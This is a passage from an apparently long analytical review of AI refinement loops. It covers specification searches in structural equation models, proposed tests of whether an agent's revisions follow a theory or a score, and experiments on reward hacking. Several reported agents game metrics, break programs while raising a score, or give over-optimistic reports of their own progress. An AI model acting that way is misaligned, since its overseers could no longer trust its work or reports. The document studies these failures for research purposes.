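Whether an agent proposed a revision before or after seeing the results is evidence of how it chose the revision, but does not seem to affect how well the results support it. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis stands in the same logical relation to the evidence whether someone proposed it before or after looking, and Colin Howson later defended a similar position. If one team arrives at a codebook by prediction and another arrives at an identical one by fitting, the two codebooks are equally good. However, how an agent chose one revision also affects how far to trust its next one before anyone has tested it.

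*State of the field*, a paper on why novel prediction matters, considers a scientist who presents a result she already had as a prediction. Most people would call this misconduct, and the paper quotes a comparison with fabricating results. The natural explanation of why it is wrong is that she claims more support for her theory than she has, which assumes that predicting a result is worth more than accommodating a known one. A follower of Keynes could instead say that the wrong lies in misrepresenting how she worked. On either explanation, a refinement loop's log needs to record what the agent had seen when it made each forecast.

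### Modification indices

Social scientists have run something like a refinement loop by hand for decades, using structural equation models. A structural equation model is a diagram of hidden traits, such as trust, with arrows for the influences between traits and arrows linking each trait to the survey questions that measure it. Most possible arrows are absent, meaning the researcher has fixed their strength at zero. Software compares the correlations implied by the diagram with those in the data and reports the mismatch as a chi-squared statistic, where lower is better.

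For each absent arrow, a modification index estimates how far chi-squared would fall if the researcher added the arrow and let the data set its strength. For a single arrow the index is

s²/v,

where s is the slope of the log-likelihood as the strength moves away from zero, and v is the variance of that slope. A steep slope means that the fit would improve quickly. The calculation needs only the current model, so the software can produce an index for every absent arrow without fitting each enlarged model. If an arrow's true strength is zero and the rest of the model is right, its index exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples.

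The usual procedure is to add the arrow with the largest index, fit the model again and repeat until no index passes the threshold. This is the loop rule from earlier, with the negative of chi-squared as the score. The threshold suits a single arrow chosen in advance, but the procedure picks the largest index out of many. The smaller search in Green and Thompson's *Can Specification Searches Be Useful for Hypothesis Generation?* (2010) had 69 candidate arrows. If all 69 had a true strength of zero and the indices were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or 97%. Statisticians call this capitalising on chance. Zheng and Bentler (2024) explain in *Improved LM Test for Robust Model Specification Searches in Covariance Structure Analysis* that the risk grows with the number of possible arrows and shrinks as the sample gets larger.

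MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz (1992) measured how much it matters. Using survey answers from 3,694 hospital employees, they recorded the first four changes the procedure made to a model of the full dataset. They then drew ten samples at each of eight sizes and ran the procedure on every sample. Green and Thompson later counted matches in the published results, one change at a time.

| People per sample | Samples with the same four changes as the full dataset | Single changes that matched one of the four |
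|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 30% |
| 250 | 0% | 55% |
| 400 | 20% | 65% |
| 800 | 40% | 68% |
| 1,200 | 60% | 82% |

No sample of 250 people, a respectable size for a survey, led to the same revised model as the full data. MacCallum and colleagues recommended that researchers write down several rival models in advance and compare those. Green and Thompson are more lenient. They accept that a search cannot confirm a model, but think that searches on large samples are reliable enough to suggest hypotheses to test on new data.

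A penalty for complexity, like the one in the causal graph loop's BIC score, does not remove the instability. Preacher and Merkle (2012), in *The Problem of Model Selection Uncertainty in Structural Equation Modeling*, drew 1,000 simulated samples of 500 from one population and used the BIC to choose among three models, none of them the true one. The first model had the best BIC in 72% of samples and the second in 24%. In one pair of samples, the second model ranked best in one and worst in the other, by margins conventionally considered strong evidence.

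Besides chance, misspecification can mislead the researcher. Green and Thompson describe errors in which an arrow improves the fit only because the model is wrong somewhere else. These misspecification errors occur even with data on the whole population, so a larger sample does not remove them.

Still, a modification index can point to a real omission. *Modification indices for diagnostic classification models* (Brown and Templin, 2020) adapted the method to educational tests, where experts fill in a table of which skills each question measures, much as people writing a codebook decide what belongs in each category. In simulations, the index was very good at detecting skills that the table had left out. A revision that follows an index may therefore be correct, but the index alone is a poor reason to believe it.

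### Thirteen arrows

Abu Nadi (2012) did this step by step in a doctoral thesis, *Influence of Culture on e-Government Acceptance in Saudi Arabia*, which surveyed 671 Saudi citizens to find out what makes people willing to deal with the government online. After testing his hypotheses, he ran an exploratory analysis, reported in an appendix. In each round he added the arrow with the largest index and fitted the model again, stopping after thirteen rounds, when no index supported another arrow between traits. The ratio of chi-squared to its degrees of freedom fell from 3.60 after the first round to 2.25 after the last. The comparative fit index, another measure of fit, rose from 0.81 to 0.91, passing the 0.90 he had classed as good.

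None of the thirteen arrows led to willingness to use the services, which the thesis set out to explain. The twelfth ran from benevolence (caring for people close to you) to power (wanting to be in charge), with a positive sign. The survey used Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which places these two on opposite sides of a circle because pursuing one tends to conflict with the other. That theory gives no obvious reason to add the arrow. A simpler explanation for the positive sign is that some people rate every value highly.

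The thirteen indices ranged from 385 down to 62, far above the 3.84 cutoff, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain the correlations behind them. The bigger problem is that an arrow in the opposite direction, or a cause common to both traits, could often remove much the same misfit, and the index can't be used to choose between these explanations.

Abu Nadi acknowledges that the new relationships are based only on the data and leaves them for future studies to confirm or reject. Cribbie (2000) makes the stronger, general claim that such changes give no substantive evidence that the model is valid, because they come from the data. An agent that wrote up the same thirteen rounds as a developing theory would make its account more persuasive without adding any evidence for the model.

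### Six tests for an agent loop

If a refinement loop keeps only edits that raise the score, the surviving edits will look score-driven even if a theory suggested all of them. The tests below therefore require the complete record of proposals, including the rejected ones. The table gives the results to expect from an agent that responds only to the score or only to the theory, though a real agent may well respond to both.

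| Test | If revisions follow the score | If revisions follow the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out check | The gain shrinks or disappears | The gain appears there too |
| Prediction stated before scoring | Only forecasts of the score itself come true | Forecasts about the subject come true as well |
| Reason ablation | The agent makes the same revisions without the theory | The revisions change |
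| Metric swap | Proposals change with the score | Proposals stay much the same |
| Sampling baseline | Independent attempts do as well as the loop | The loop does better, because revisions build on each other |
| Declined gain | The agent takes every gain on offer | The agent gives up gains that the theory forbids |

A held-out check can use new data, a new measure or both. New data with the old measure will expose a fit to noise but not gaming, because a catch-all category covers new interviews as easily as old ones. It will also miss misspecification errors, which recur in any sample from the same population. A sound revision can also fail the check by chance, and MacCallum and colleagues warn that cross-validation results "may behave erratically".

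Checking a new measure detects more, but the measure can fall for reasons other than fitting to the score. In his main analysis, Abu Nadi dropped five weak questions, and the comparative fit index rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The reliability of the self-direction scale, which lost two of its four questions, fell from 0.61 to 0.45, but halving any scale with that initial reliability would have about the same effect.

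In the prediction test, the agent writes down what a change should do before anyone scores it. The forecast must be about something the scoring formula does not already determine. An agent that understands coverage can correctly predict that a broader category will raise it, without any theory of why patients stop taking medicine. A useful forecast specifies which passages should move to a new category and which should stay. The agent's forecasts also have to beat the base rate. If 70% of edits raise the score anyway, an agent that always forecasts a rise will be right 70% of the time. And if the agent can run the scorer privately first, or saw the dataset in training, its prediction is an accommodation of evidence it already had.

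Reason ablation removes the theory or the hypothesis step from the loop, but the model may still know the theory. An agent revising rules for diagnosing tumours may already know the pathology, so if its revisions stay the same, it may still be using the theory from memory. Revisions may also change for reasons unrelated to the theory's content, because a paragraph of theory gives the model more text to work with and may prompt it to reason for longer. Replacing the theory with a rival of equal length and detail largely addresses both problems. If the theory guides the agent, the agent's proposals should move towards whatever the rival calls for.

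A metric swap changes the score while the theory stays fixed. It is informative only if the revision in question raises the old score and lowers the new one. A revision that raises both will probably survive the swap whether it came from the theory or from fitting the score. Some change is normal even without a swap, since Preacher and Merkle's simulations led to different choices under one unchanged criterion. The comparison therefore needs several runs with the old score to show how much proposals usually vary. An agent may also reasonably take a new score as evidence about what its users want. Telling it that the purpose is the same helps, though it may not be enough.

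The sampling baseline compares the loop with the best of several one-shot attempts, given the same number of evaluations. Suppose one-shot codebooks score 0.70 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the scores are normally distributed. The best of 15 will then average about 0.75, so a loop that reaches 0.75 after 15 evaluations has done no better than repeated sampling. Failing to beat the baseline is strong evidence against a claim that reasoning produced the gains. A loop that does beat it provides only weak evidence for a theory, because plain hill climbing can also accumulate small improvements. A loop constrained by its theory may score below the baseline because the theory rules out some changes that would raise the score.

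The last test is to look for those refusals, and Abu Nadi's main analysis has several. He refused to let measurement errors correlate because it would hide a lack of validity, to drop more questions because it might compromise the theory, and to remove outliers because the findings might no longer apply to the wider population. Each change could have improved the fit, and without them he accepted a comparative fit index of 0.88. His record is still mixed, because he had already removed one of Schwartz's ten values from the model to deal with overlapping scales.

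It is easy to miss when an agent refuses an edit that would raise the score but contradict its theory. If the acceptance rule is automatic, the agent can refuse only by not proposing the edit, which leaves no record. A tester can get round this by giving the agent such an edit. Even then, a refusal may come from general caution or from an instruction that happens to cover the case. It may also be a mistake, because agents, like scientists, can cling to a bad theory.

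A scoring method can itself rule out revisions that conflict with the theory. Brown and Templin's model requires that mastering a skill makes a correct answer more likely, so their index counts only evidence in that direction. A strong negative effect would improve an unrestricted model's fit, but their model excludes it. The theory then constrains the revision, and the people who wrote the constraint deserve the credit.

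### Why a written rationale is weak evidence

An agent's explanation is weak evidence of whether a revision is driven by theory or by the score, because a model can justify either kind. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of theory-driven revisions and 85% of score-driven ones come with a convincing rationale. A reader who began with even odds should move to only a 53% probability that the revision is theory-driven after seeing such a rationale. If agents decline a planted score gain in 30% of theory-driven cases and 2% of score-driven ones, the same reader should move to 94% after a single refusal.

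People also misstate the reasons for their choices, often sincerely. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position.

Statistical searches encourage the same kind of explanation. Zheng and Bentler reanalysed a study of American national identity with their improved index, which suggested adding an arrow to the model. They write that the arrow reinforces the study's original argument and brings out the role of identity in emotions such as anger, which the original model had overlooked. That may well be true, but they interpreted the arrow only after the index had suggested it, and the original argument could hardly have ruled out the arrow, since that argument had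 not mentioned anger.

A rationale is more useful when it predicts a result and states what would make the agent drop the revision. For example, an agent might write, "This split should leave the cost category unchanged, and I would drop it if reminders helped both groups equally." Unlike "This split reflects the theory," which is compatible with any result, this rationale can turn out to be wrong, and a later reader can check whether the agent followed its own condition for dropping the split.

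### The two codebook revisions

Two revisions of the invented codebook each raise the score from 0.70 to 0.78. Revision A merges three categories into "personal circumstances", and revision B splits missed doses into deliberate and unintended ones. The results that follow are also invented.

Scoring new interviews in the old way would not separate revisions A and B, because A's vague label would be just as vague on new passages and both gains would hold up. The measure of theory fit would favour B, but the team built it from the theory, so the result would show only that B suits the theory. A trial of reminders would be a better check. If patients who forget and patients who decide to stop need different help, reminders should work mainly for the first group. Suppose 45 of 100 patients coded as forgetting resume their medicine after a reminder, compared with 15 of 100 coded as choosing to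 skip. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. The team could have stated this prediction in advance, and revision A provides no comparable one. Equal rates would have counted against the theory while leaving B's score at 0.78.

That trial would support the theory and the split, but the agent could still have reached B by luck while optimising the score. To find out how the agent arrives at its proposals, the team could run the loop 20 times with its theory and 20 times with a rival theory that divides patients by the severity of their side effects. If B turns up in 14 runs with the original theory and 5 with the rival, the theory is probably shaping the proposals, although the agent can clearly reach B without it. If A turns up in 8 runs with the original theory and 9 with the rival, the original theory isn't preventing the agent from proposing A, even though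 it rules A out.

A metric swap needs a different replacement score for each revision. To test B, the team can replace the whole score with agreement between two coders, which should penalise B because deliberate and accidental skipping are hard to tell apart in a short passage. An agent that keeps proposing B after this swap has some reason other than the score. To test A, the team can replace the whole score with the share of passages for which a reader can recover the specific reason from the category. This should penalise A, and an agent that was following the score will stop proposing it. The sampling baseline can't help the team choose between A and B, since both score 0.78. It would only show whether the team needed a loop to reach them.

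Finally, the team could offer revision A to the agent directly, tell it the gain is 0.08, and see whether it accepts. As a control, the team could also offer a merger that the theory allows and that has the same gain, such as combining the categories for forgetting at home and forgetting while travelling. An agent guided by the theory should refuse revision A and accept the control. If it refuses both, it is probably avoiding mergers in general.

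## Experiments on what repeated scoring does to revisions

Testing whether a loop's score still tracks quality after many revisions requires measuring quality separately from the score. Six experiments from 2024 to 2026 did this at least partly. In four of them, the score or the agent's own account of its progress diverged from quality. In the other two, following a metric seems to have improved the work, although most of the evidence comes from the metric itself. None of the six gave the agent a theory of its subject, so they show how scoring affects revisions when little else constrains the agent.

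### Judges that see only the text

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model, the writer, revise 23 college application essays by human applicants, using feedback from another, the judge. The writer and judge were copies of the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both since superseded. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The writer then rewrote the essay, five times in all.

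Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to provide an outside measure of quality. Three of them graded each version using the judge's rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same series of rewrites. The researchers also added an offline judge, which used the same model and rubric but had no memory of earlier rounds and no influence on later ones.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose and stayed high, while the human marks fell in the last round. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human marks. GPT-3.5 could therefore mark these essays roughly as people did, and its marks diverged from theirs only when its context included the loop's history.

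Pan and colleagues varied that history by showing the author and the judge, two copies of the same model, either one or three previous rounds each. The gap between judge and humans appeared when both copies saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider at three than at one. When the copies saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because a pair that saw one and three rounds had more to read than a pair that saw one each. Pan and colleagues suggest that copies with the same context make the same mistakes, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. That is plausible, but the test used 23 essays, so the gap may have shrunk rather than disappeared, and the experiment never paired two different models.

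The loop kept every rewrite, so the inflated marks did not come from selecting rewrites that happened to score well. This looks more like causal Goodhart, where the author changes whatever raises the judge's marks without improving the essay. Human marks levelled off after one rewrite or got worse on every quality except grammar and punctuation. For those two, human and judge marks both kept rising, perhaps because readers agree on whether a comma is correct.

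GPT-4 produced a smaller gap, and the human marks for its essays rose in the later rounds. In 2024, this gave reason to hope that better models would solve the problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested a frontier model as the agent and a stronger model as the judge, on a task where the judge could not see the result.

The agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A formula determined whether each simulated visitor signed up, based on whether the page had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. The same simulated visitors returned after every edit, so any change in sign-ups came from the edit and not from chance. Park and Choi ran the simulator on a separate network and checked before each run that the agent could not reach it.

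In one run, the loop accepted every change that the agent called an improvement, and the agent recorded six improvements. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 47 when the agent removed two steps, to 95 when it wrote a new headline and added a clear button, and to 104 when it removed a verification step. They then fell to 98 when it added a line about the site's popularity, to 97 when it added an email field to the front page, and to 91 when it added a quotation from a named customer.

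Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which edits to keep, running each three times with six edits per run. The first relied on the agent's own assessment of its edits. The second used the stronger model, which was given the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. This model was told to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could make the page heavier and put visitors off. The third kept an edit only if sign-ups had risen. The counts in the table below are derived from the rates Park and Choi report. The sign-up figures are averages, and the average starting point was 33.3.

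| Who decides | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The sign-up count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The record in the last row is perfect by definition, because the loop used the same count to accept edits and to grade them. The stronger model's errors are more informative. It accepted a new banner and list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. Its reasons were good general advice about web design, but nothing in the files showed how these visitors would respond.

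In a control task, success depended on five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three sign-up steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, but half of the edits that the loop accepted based on the agent's own claim still achieved nothing. This comparison is the best evidence from the six experiments about what causes the problem, because the agent and judge stayed the same and only whether success could be checked in the files changed.

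Under each evaluator, ten of the agent's 18 proposed edits failed to help. The choice of evaluator therefore changed which edits survived, but apparently not which ones the agent proposed. Park and Choi also ran a version in which the agent learned only whether the loop had accepted its edit, without any numbers. It finished with 110.0 sign-ups on average, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. With three runs of each version and overlapping results, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of showing the agent the numbers.

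Park and Choi wrote the visitors' formula themselves. It gives no credit for testimonials, so they can't help a page but can hurt it by making it longer or heavier. Different weights would have produced different error rates. Park and Choi reply that real website experiments show the same pattern, with about two-thirds of plausible ideas failing by some reports. They also changed their measure of error after registering the study. The original measure counted only accepted edits that left sign-ups exactly the same, and every evaluator scores zero errors on it. The new measure makes more sense because it also counts accepted edits that lowered sign-ups.

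The sign-up count is a proxy. Removing a verification step raised it in one run, but in another the judge rejected an edit that removed one because it would let in unverified accounts. The study counts that rejection as an error, though many businesses would also reject the edit.

The idea for the experiment came from a live web service whose agent had judged its own work for about six weeks. The agent passed all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It kept producing analysis even after it noticed the stagnation, because the acceptance rule rewarded new analysis.

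### A score that rests on six patients

An evaluator with correct labels can still mislead a loop if it has too few of them. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that rewrote the prompt Llama 3.1 70B used to decide whether a hospital note recorded a given symptom. The loop used 200 of 400 clinician-labelled notes for development, and the researchers kept the other 200 for validation. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and the "brain fog" of Long COVID in 3%, or about six notes in each half.

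The loop had minimum targets for sensitivity (the share of notes recording the symptom that it flagged) and specificity (the share of other notes that it left unflagged). If both were below target, it worked on sensitivity first. One agent explained each error of the relevant kind, and another turned the explanations into a new prompt. The loop also tracked F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged notes that record the symptom). If F1 fell, the loop went back to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid.

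Even with these precautions, the prompts got worse. The table gives F1 on the validation notes. The guiding agent, which has its own column, was an extra agent that redirected the loop whenever results stopped improving.

| Symptom | First iteration | Seventh iteration | With guiding agent | Best iteration in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
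| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1 and 0. The third and sixth prompts found none of the cases, yet their accuracy was 95% to 97%. Only six of the 200 notes were true cases, so answering "no" for every note would give 97% accuracy. Each missed case lowers accuracy by half a percentage point and sensitivity by almost 17 points.

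The paper behind Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a failure that fits overcorrection better than metric gaming. Stricter wording removed false alarms along with the few real cases, looser wording brought both back, and the swings grew. The summary says the system boosted its scores by becoming more conservative, which would be a clear case of metric gaming. The paper doesn't support that, because the loop revised against sensitivity, specificity and F1, and a prompt that finds no cases could not score well with an F1 of zero. Accuracy did not drive the loop, but anyone who read only that figure would have missed the failure.

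The guiding agent worsened the results for brain fog. It achieved the highest F1 on the development notes, 0.47, with a prompt that scored zero on the validation notes. Cagan and colleagues also tried a selector, which let all seven iterations finish and then picked the one with the best development score. They conclude that selecting afterwards works better than intervening during the run.

However, the selector picked the first iteration for all three symptoms. It avoided the damage by discarding every later revision, so the result is equally good evidence for stopping after one iteration. For shortness of breath, the guiding agent did as well as the selector. The selector also missed the second brain fog prompt, which scored 0.44 on the validation notes, although that score is the highest of seven, measured on six cases, and probably overstates the prompt's performance.

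Cagan and colleagues report that the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. That holds for the swings in sensitivity, but the falls in F1 don't follow the order of rarity. From first to last iteration, F1 fell 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath. The study ran only one series of iterations per symptom, which is too few to separate the effect of rarity from whatever else made one symptom harder than another.

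### One dataset, two metrics

In the experiments so far, the refinement loop used one score while the researchers kept a better measure out of it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, gave agents the same data and task but different metrics. The data came from a word game in which 209 players in 28 sessions formed words from letters and could ask their neighbours for more letters. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. In half the runs they built a model to predict each player's next action, and in the other half they built a simulator of whole games.

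For each task, He and colleagues told the agent to optimise one of two metrics, then scored its work on both, using sessions the agent had never seen. The 144 scheduled runs also varied the amount of training data and how much reasoning the agent did, and 140 of them produced valid results.

All four metrics came out better on average in the runs that had them as the goal. The gap was largest for a measure of how well a model predicts rare actions. On occasions when a player did something other than sit idle, this measure asks how much probability the model gave to the true action, compared with how common that action is overall. If ê is the action's overall frequency and p̂ the probability that the model gave it, each such occasion contributes

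(p̂ − ê)/ê,

and the score is the average. Occasions when the player sat idle don't count at all, which leaves an obvious loophole. Suppose, for illustration, that players are idle 91% of the time and take each of three other actions 3% of the time. A model that always gives idling no chance and each of the others one-third scores (0.333 − 0.03)/0.03, or about 10, where the plain frequencies score 0. It knows nothing about any player and is wrong about idling 91% of the time. An agent that shifts even some probability away from idling will gain in the same way, which may be part of the reason that the gap was so large.

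One simulator metric measured how much each word differed from the player's previous word, and compared real games with simulated ones. Some agents built simulators specifically to reproduce those differences. These simulators had a median error of about 0.16, compared with 0.63 for simulators that replayed templates of real games.

This comes close to the metric swap described earlier, since the data and task stayed the same and the agents' models changed with the metric. It can't show that the agents abandoned a theory for a score, because they had no theory to abandon and were following instructions. The gains also held up on new sessions, so the agents had not simply fitted noise. But someone who wanted a good general account of how people play this game would have received a different specialised model depending on which metric they named. He and colleagues ran each configuration only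 once and describe the specialisation without formally testing it.

Increasing the amount of reasoning had no statistically significant effect on the assigned metric in any of the four conditions after correction for multiple tests. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, median token use, excluding cached tokens, roughly tripled for Claude Code and more than doubled for Codex.

The agents' reports on their own work were reliable for prediction, where He and colleagues flagged one of 72 runs as overconfident. They were much less reliable for simulation. When the goal was to match individual players' statistics, 83% of Claude Code's reports and about half of Codex's were too optimistic.

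At least 90% of each simulator's games also had to obey the rules. Four simulators failed this test, all in runs where the goal was to match the differences between successive words. The worst one ignored how many copies of each letter a player held, so only one game in 900 was legal. It had scored well on the agent's own checks.

### Metrics that improved the work

The largest of the experiments provides the strongest support for letting an agent follow a metric. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) studied refactoring, or reorganising a program to make it easier to maintain without changing what it does. They had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs twice each, for 49,240 runs. The programs were written by people for programming competitions, in C++, Java and Python. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single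 graphics processor.

In one run the agent relied on its own judgement of what needed fixing. In the other it could call a commercial tool that lists a program's structural faults with their locations and computes a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10. The agent could check its work and try again in both runs, but it never saw the tests that showed whether the program still worked. Hagatulah and colleagues counted a refactoring as effective if the program compiled, passed its tests and had a higher CodeHealth score than before.

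Guidance raised the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it, which is the share of runs in which the score rose but the program no longer worked.

| Language | Guidance | Score rose | Score rose, program works | Score rose, program broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | No | 30.6% | 17.6% | 13.0% |
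| C++ | Yes | 69.6% | 42.8% | 26.8% |
| Java | No | 46.9% | 33.6% | 13.3% |
| Java | Yes | 81.8% | 54.8% | 27.0% |
| Python | No | 43.0% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Python | Yes | 77.2% | 60.3% | 16.9% |

A refactoring that raises the score but breaks the program counts as metric gaming. Guidance roughly doubled the number of these refactorings, and also the number of good ones. The share of score increases that came with a broken program changed much less, from 42% to 39% in C++, from 28% to 33% in Java and from 20% to 22% in Python. A user with good tests could discard the broken programs, which a gate would do automatically. A user without tests would end up with more broken programs than before, even though their scores had improved.

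Guidance also changed the kinds of edits the agent made. Hagatulah and colleagues checked this in the Java and Python programs with RefactoringMiner, a separate program that compares the structure of code before and after an edit and doesn't use CodeHealth. Without guidance, the agent mostly renamed things. In Java, variable renaming fell from 41% of edits to 16% with guidance, while moving part of a long function into a new function rose from 6% to 45%. The guided agent made fewer edits overall, so these percentages somewhat exaggerate the change, but the number of these moves still rose from about 11,100 to about 34,900. Python showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

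RefactoringMiner's results show that the agent restructured programs instead of relabelling their parts, but they don't show that the new structure was better, and in one respect it was worse. When the agent split long functions, it often passed long lists of values between the pieces, which makes them depend heavily on each other. In the Java programs, the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825 with guidance and to about 2,800 without it, so guidance made an existing weakness worse. CodeHealth combines all the faults into one number, so, as with a weighted sum, a program can gain more from shorter functions than it loses from the added dependence between them.

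Guided programs also failed their tests more often, with failures rising from 15.2% to 20.0% of all runs in C++, from 12.6% to 19.1% in Java and from 12.1% to 15.5% in Python. Guidance did the most damage to programs that started in poor condition. Hagatulah and colleagues estimate that it lowers the share of effective refactorings when the initial score is below 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python. These thresholds are rough because only about 1% to 2% of the programs scored that low and some of the C++ failures were caused by the tool's server crashing. Guided runs used three to five times as many tokens as unguided ones.

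The study's main weakness is that it used CodeHealth both to guide the agent and to judge its success. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the gains as improvements under that metric. They point out that earlier research linked higher CodeHealth to fewer defects and faster development. But that research presumably looked at code that nobody had rewritten to raise its score, and the correlation may not hold for code that has been. The paper also discloses that Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells the CodeHealth tool. The data and scripts are available for others to check.

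It is also unclear how much the metric itself contributed. The guided agent had different instructions, a list of specific faults and feedback from outside the model, and the experiment did not test these separately. Another tool that pointed to specific lines might have worked equally well.

Hagatulah and colleagues read seven of the agent's logs. In one, the agent tried three times to remove a fault from a search function, failed, and decided that the remaining structure was part of the algorithm. It then stopped, although the tool still reported the fault. The agent arrived at this reason only after its attempts had failed, even though its decision to stop resembles declining a gain on principle.

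The codebook loop from Yi and colleagues gives weaker evidence of improvement. They tested it on five collections of texts, including interviews with families affected by heart disease and Reddit posts about stress. They ran the loop five independent times on each collection, with up to ten iterations per run, using GPT-4o mini throughout. The score was the average of five measures, each from 0 to 1. The table compares the first codebook with whichever iteration scored highest.

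| Texts | First codebook | Best iteration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, coronary artery condition | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.039 |
| Interviews, single-ventricle heart disease | 0.632 | 0.688 | 0.056 |
| Video transcripts | 0.469 | 0.533 | 0.064 |
| Reddit posts | 0.414 | 0.462 | 0.048 |
| Interviews with researchers | 0.564 | 0.571 | 0.007 |

The first four gains were statistically significant. But comparing the first codebook with the best one is biased towards showing improvement, because the best can't score lower than the first if the first is among the candidates. If ten codebooks were equally good and their scores varied only through noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would beat the first by about 0.046 on average. Replication doesn't remove this bias, because the average of differences that are never negative will tend to be significantly above zero with enough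 replicates. Comparing the first codebook with the last, or checking the best one on held-out data, would have been fairer.

The bias probably doesn't explain all of the gains. The interviews with researchers went through the same procedure and gained only 0.007, which suggests that noise alone does not always produce large gains. Reusability, one of the five measures, also rose steadily across iterations in all five collections, and picking an iteration that scored well by chance would not create that trend. In the two sets of heart disease interviews, reusability roughly doubled.

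Reusability is the share of a codebook's codes that the model uses at least once on new texts. A loop can raise it by writing codes that apply more widely or by having fewer codes. If the model uses 20 of a codebook's 200 codes, reusability is 0.10. Merging the 180 unused codes into 80 raises reusability to 0.20 and the overall score by 0.02, without changing the 20 codes in use. Researchers may well prefer the shorter codebook, but shortening it is a smaller achievement than finding better categories.

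Scores for how well and how completely the codes described new passages stayed about level during refinement, and several simpler methods that wrote a codebook in one pass did better on both. The refined codebooks had the highest overall score on four of the five collections because that score gives equal weight to reusability and to consistency between old and new texts. Someone who mainly wanted good descriptions of what patients said might have preferred one of the simpler methods.

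For the two sets of heart disease interviews, Yi and colleagues compared the generated themes with themes that human experts had identified independently. The average cosine similarity was about 0.49, where 1 would mean that the vectors representing the texts point in the same direction. They compared only the finished themes, so the result can't show whether refinement brought the generated themes closer to the experts'.

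### Conditions that separate the two groups

The results differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. The essay study used human graders, the website study used sign-ups, and the clinical study used labelled notes that the loop never used. The refactoring and codebook studies relied mainly on the score that had guided the loop or chosen the winner. By that standard, GPT-3.5's essays would also have been a success, since the judge in the loop gave them higher marks. Hagatulah and colleagues also measured whether the programs still worked, which the agent could not see, and the result was slightly worse with guidance than without it.

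The results depended on whether the evaluator could see the relevant evidence. A tool can find an overlong function by reading the program, and a judge can count sign-up steps by reading the page, but neither can learn how visitors will react just by reading. The control task from Park and Choi supports this. The refactoring results are also consistent with it, because the guided agent improved what the tool could read but did more damage to behaviour that only running the program would reveal. So are the essay marks, where agreement lasted longest on grammar.

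The clinical study had so few brain fog cases that a change in wording that gained or lost two of them moved sensitivity by a third. CodeHealth doesn't have this problem because it is a fixed calculation on the whole file rather than on a sample of cases.

Gains also tended to come early. The website's three real improvements were the first three edits, the essays stopped improving on most qualities after one rewrite, and the clinical selector never chose anything later than the first iteration. Later revisions have little left to gain but still risk making the output worse, which fits Hu and Tang's analysis. Reusability in the codebook study was an exception and kept rising for ten iterations. The guided agent broke the worst programs most often, even though they had the most room for improvement.

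The experiments also differ in whether the score changed what the agents proposed. In the website experiment, it apparently did not. The harm came from accepting bad edits that the agent would have suggested anyway, and a better acceptance rule was enough to prevent it. In the word game and the refactoring experiment, the agents knew what the metric rewarded and built their work around it. The comparison is tentative because the tasks and models differed, but it suggests that agents adapt to a score much more when they know what goes into it than when they see only the result. If so, hiding the details would make gaming harder, but it would also remove the list of specific faults that probably helped the refactoring agent stop renaming variables.

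## Experiments that remove the hypothesis and prediction steps

One way to make an agent's revisions follow reasons is to require it to state a hypothesis before each change, predict the result, and explain any wrong prediction. A reason ablation tests this by running the same loop without those steps. *The Little Scientist* reports such an ablation with ten versions of one loop. The steps did not raise scores and may have lowered them. There is less evidence on whether they changed how the agent achieved its scores, which matters more for metric gaming.

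### A worksheet for every edit

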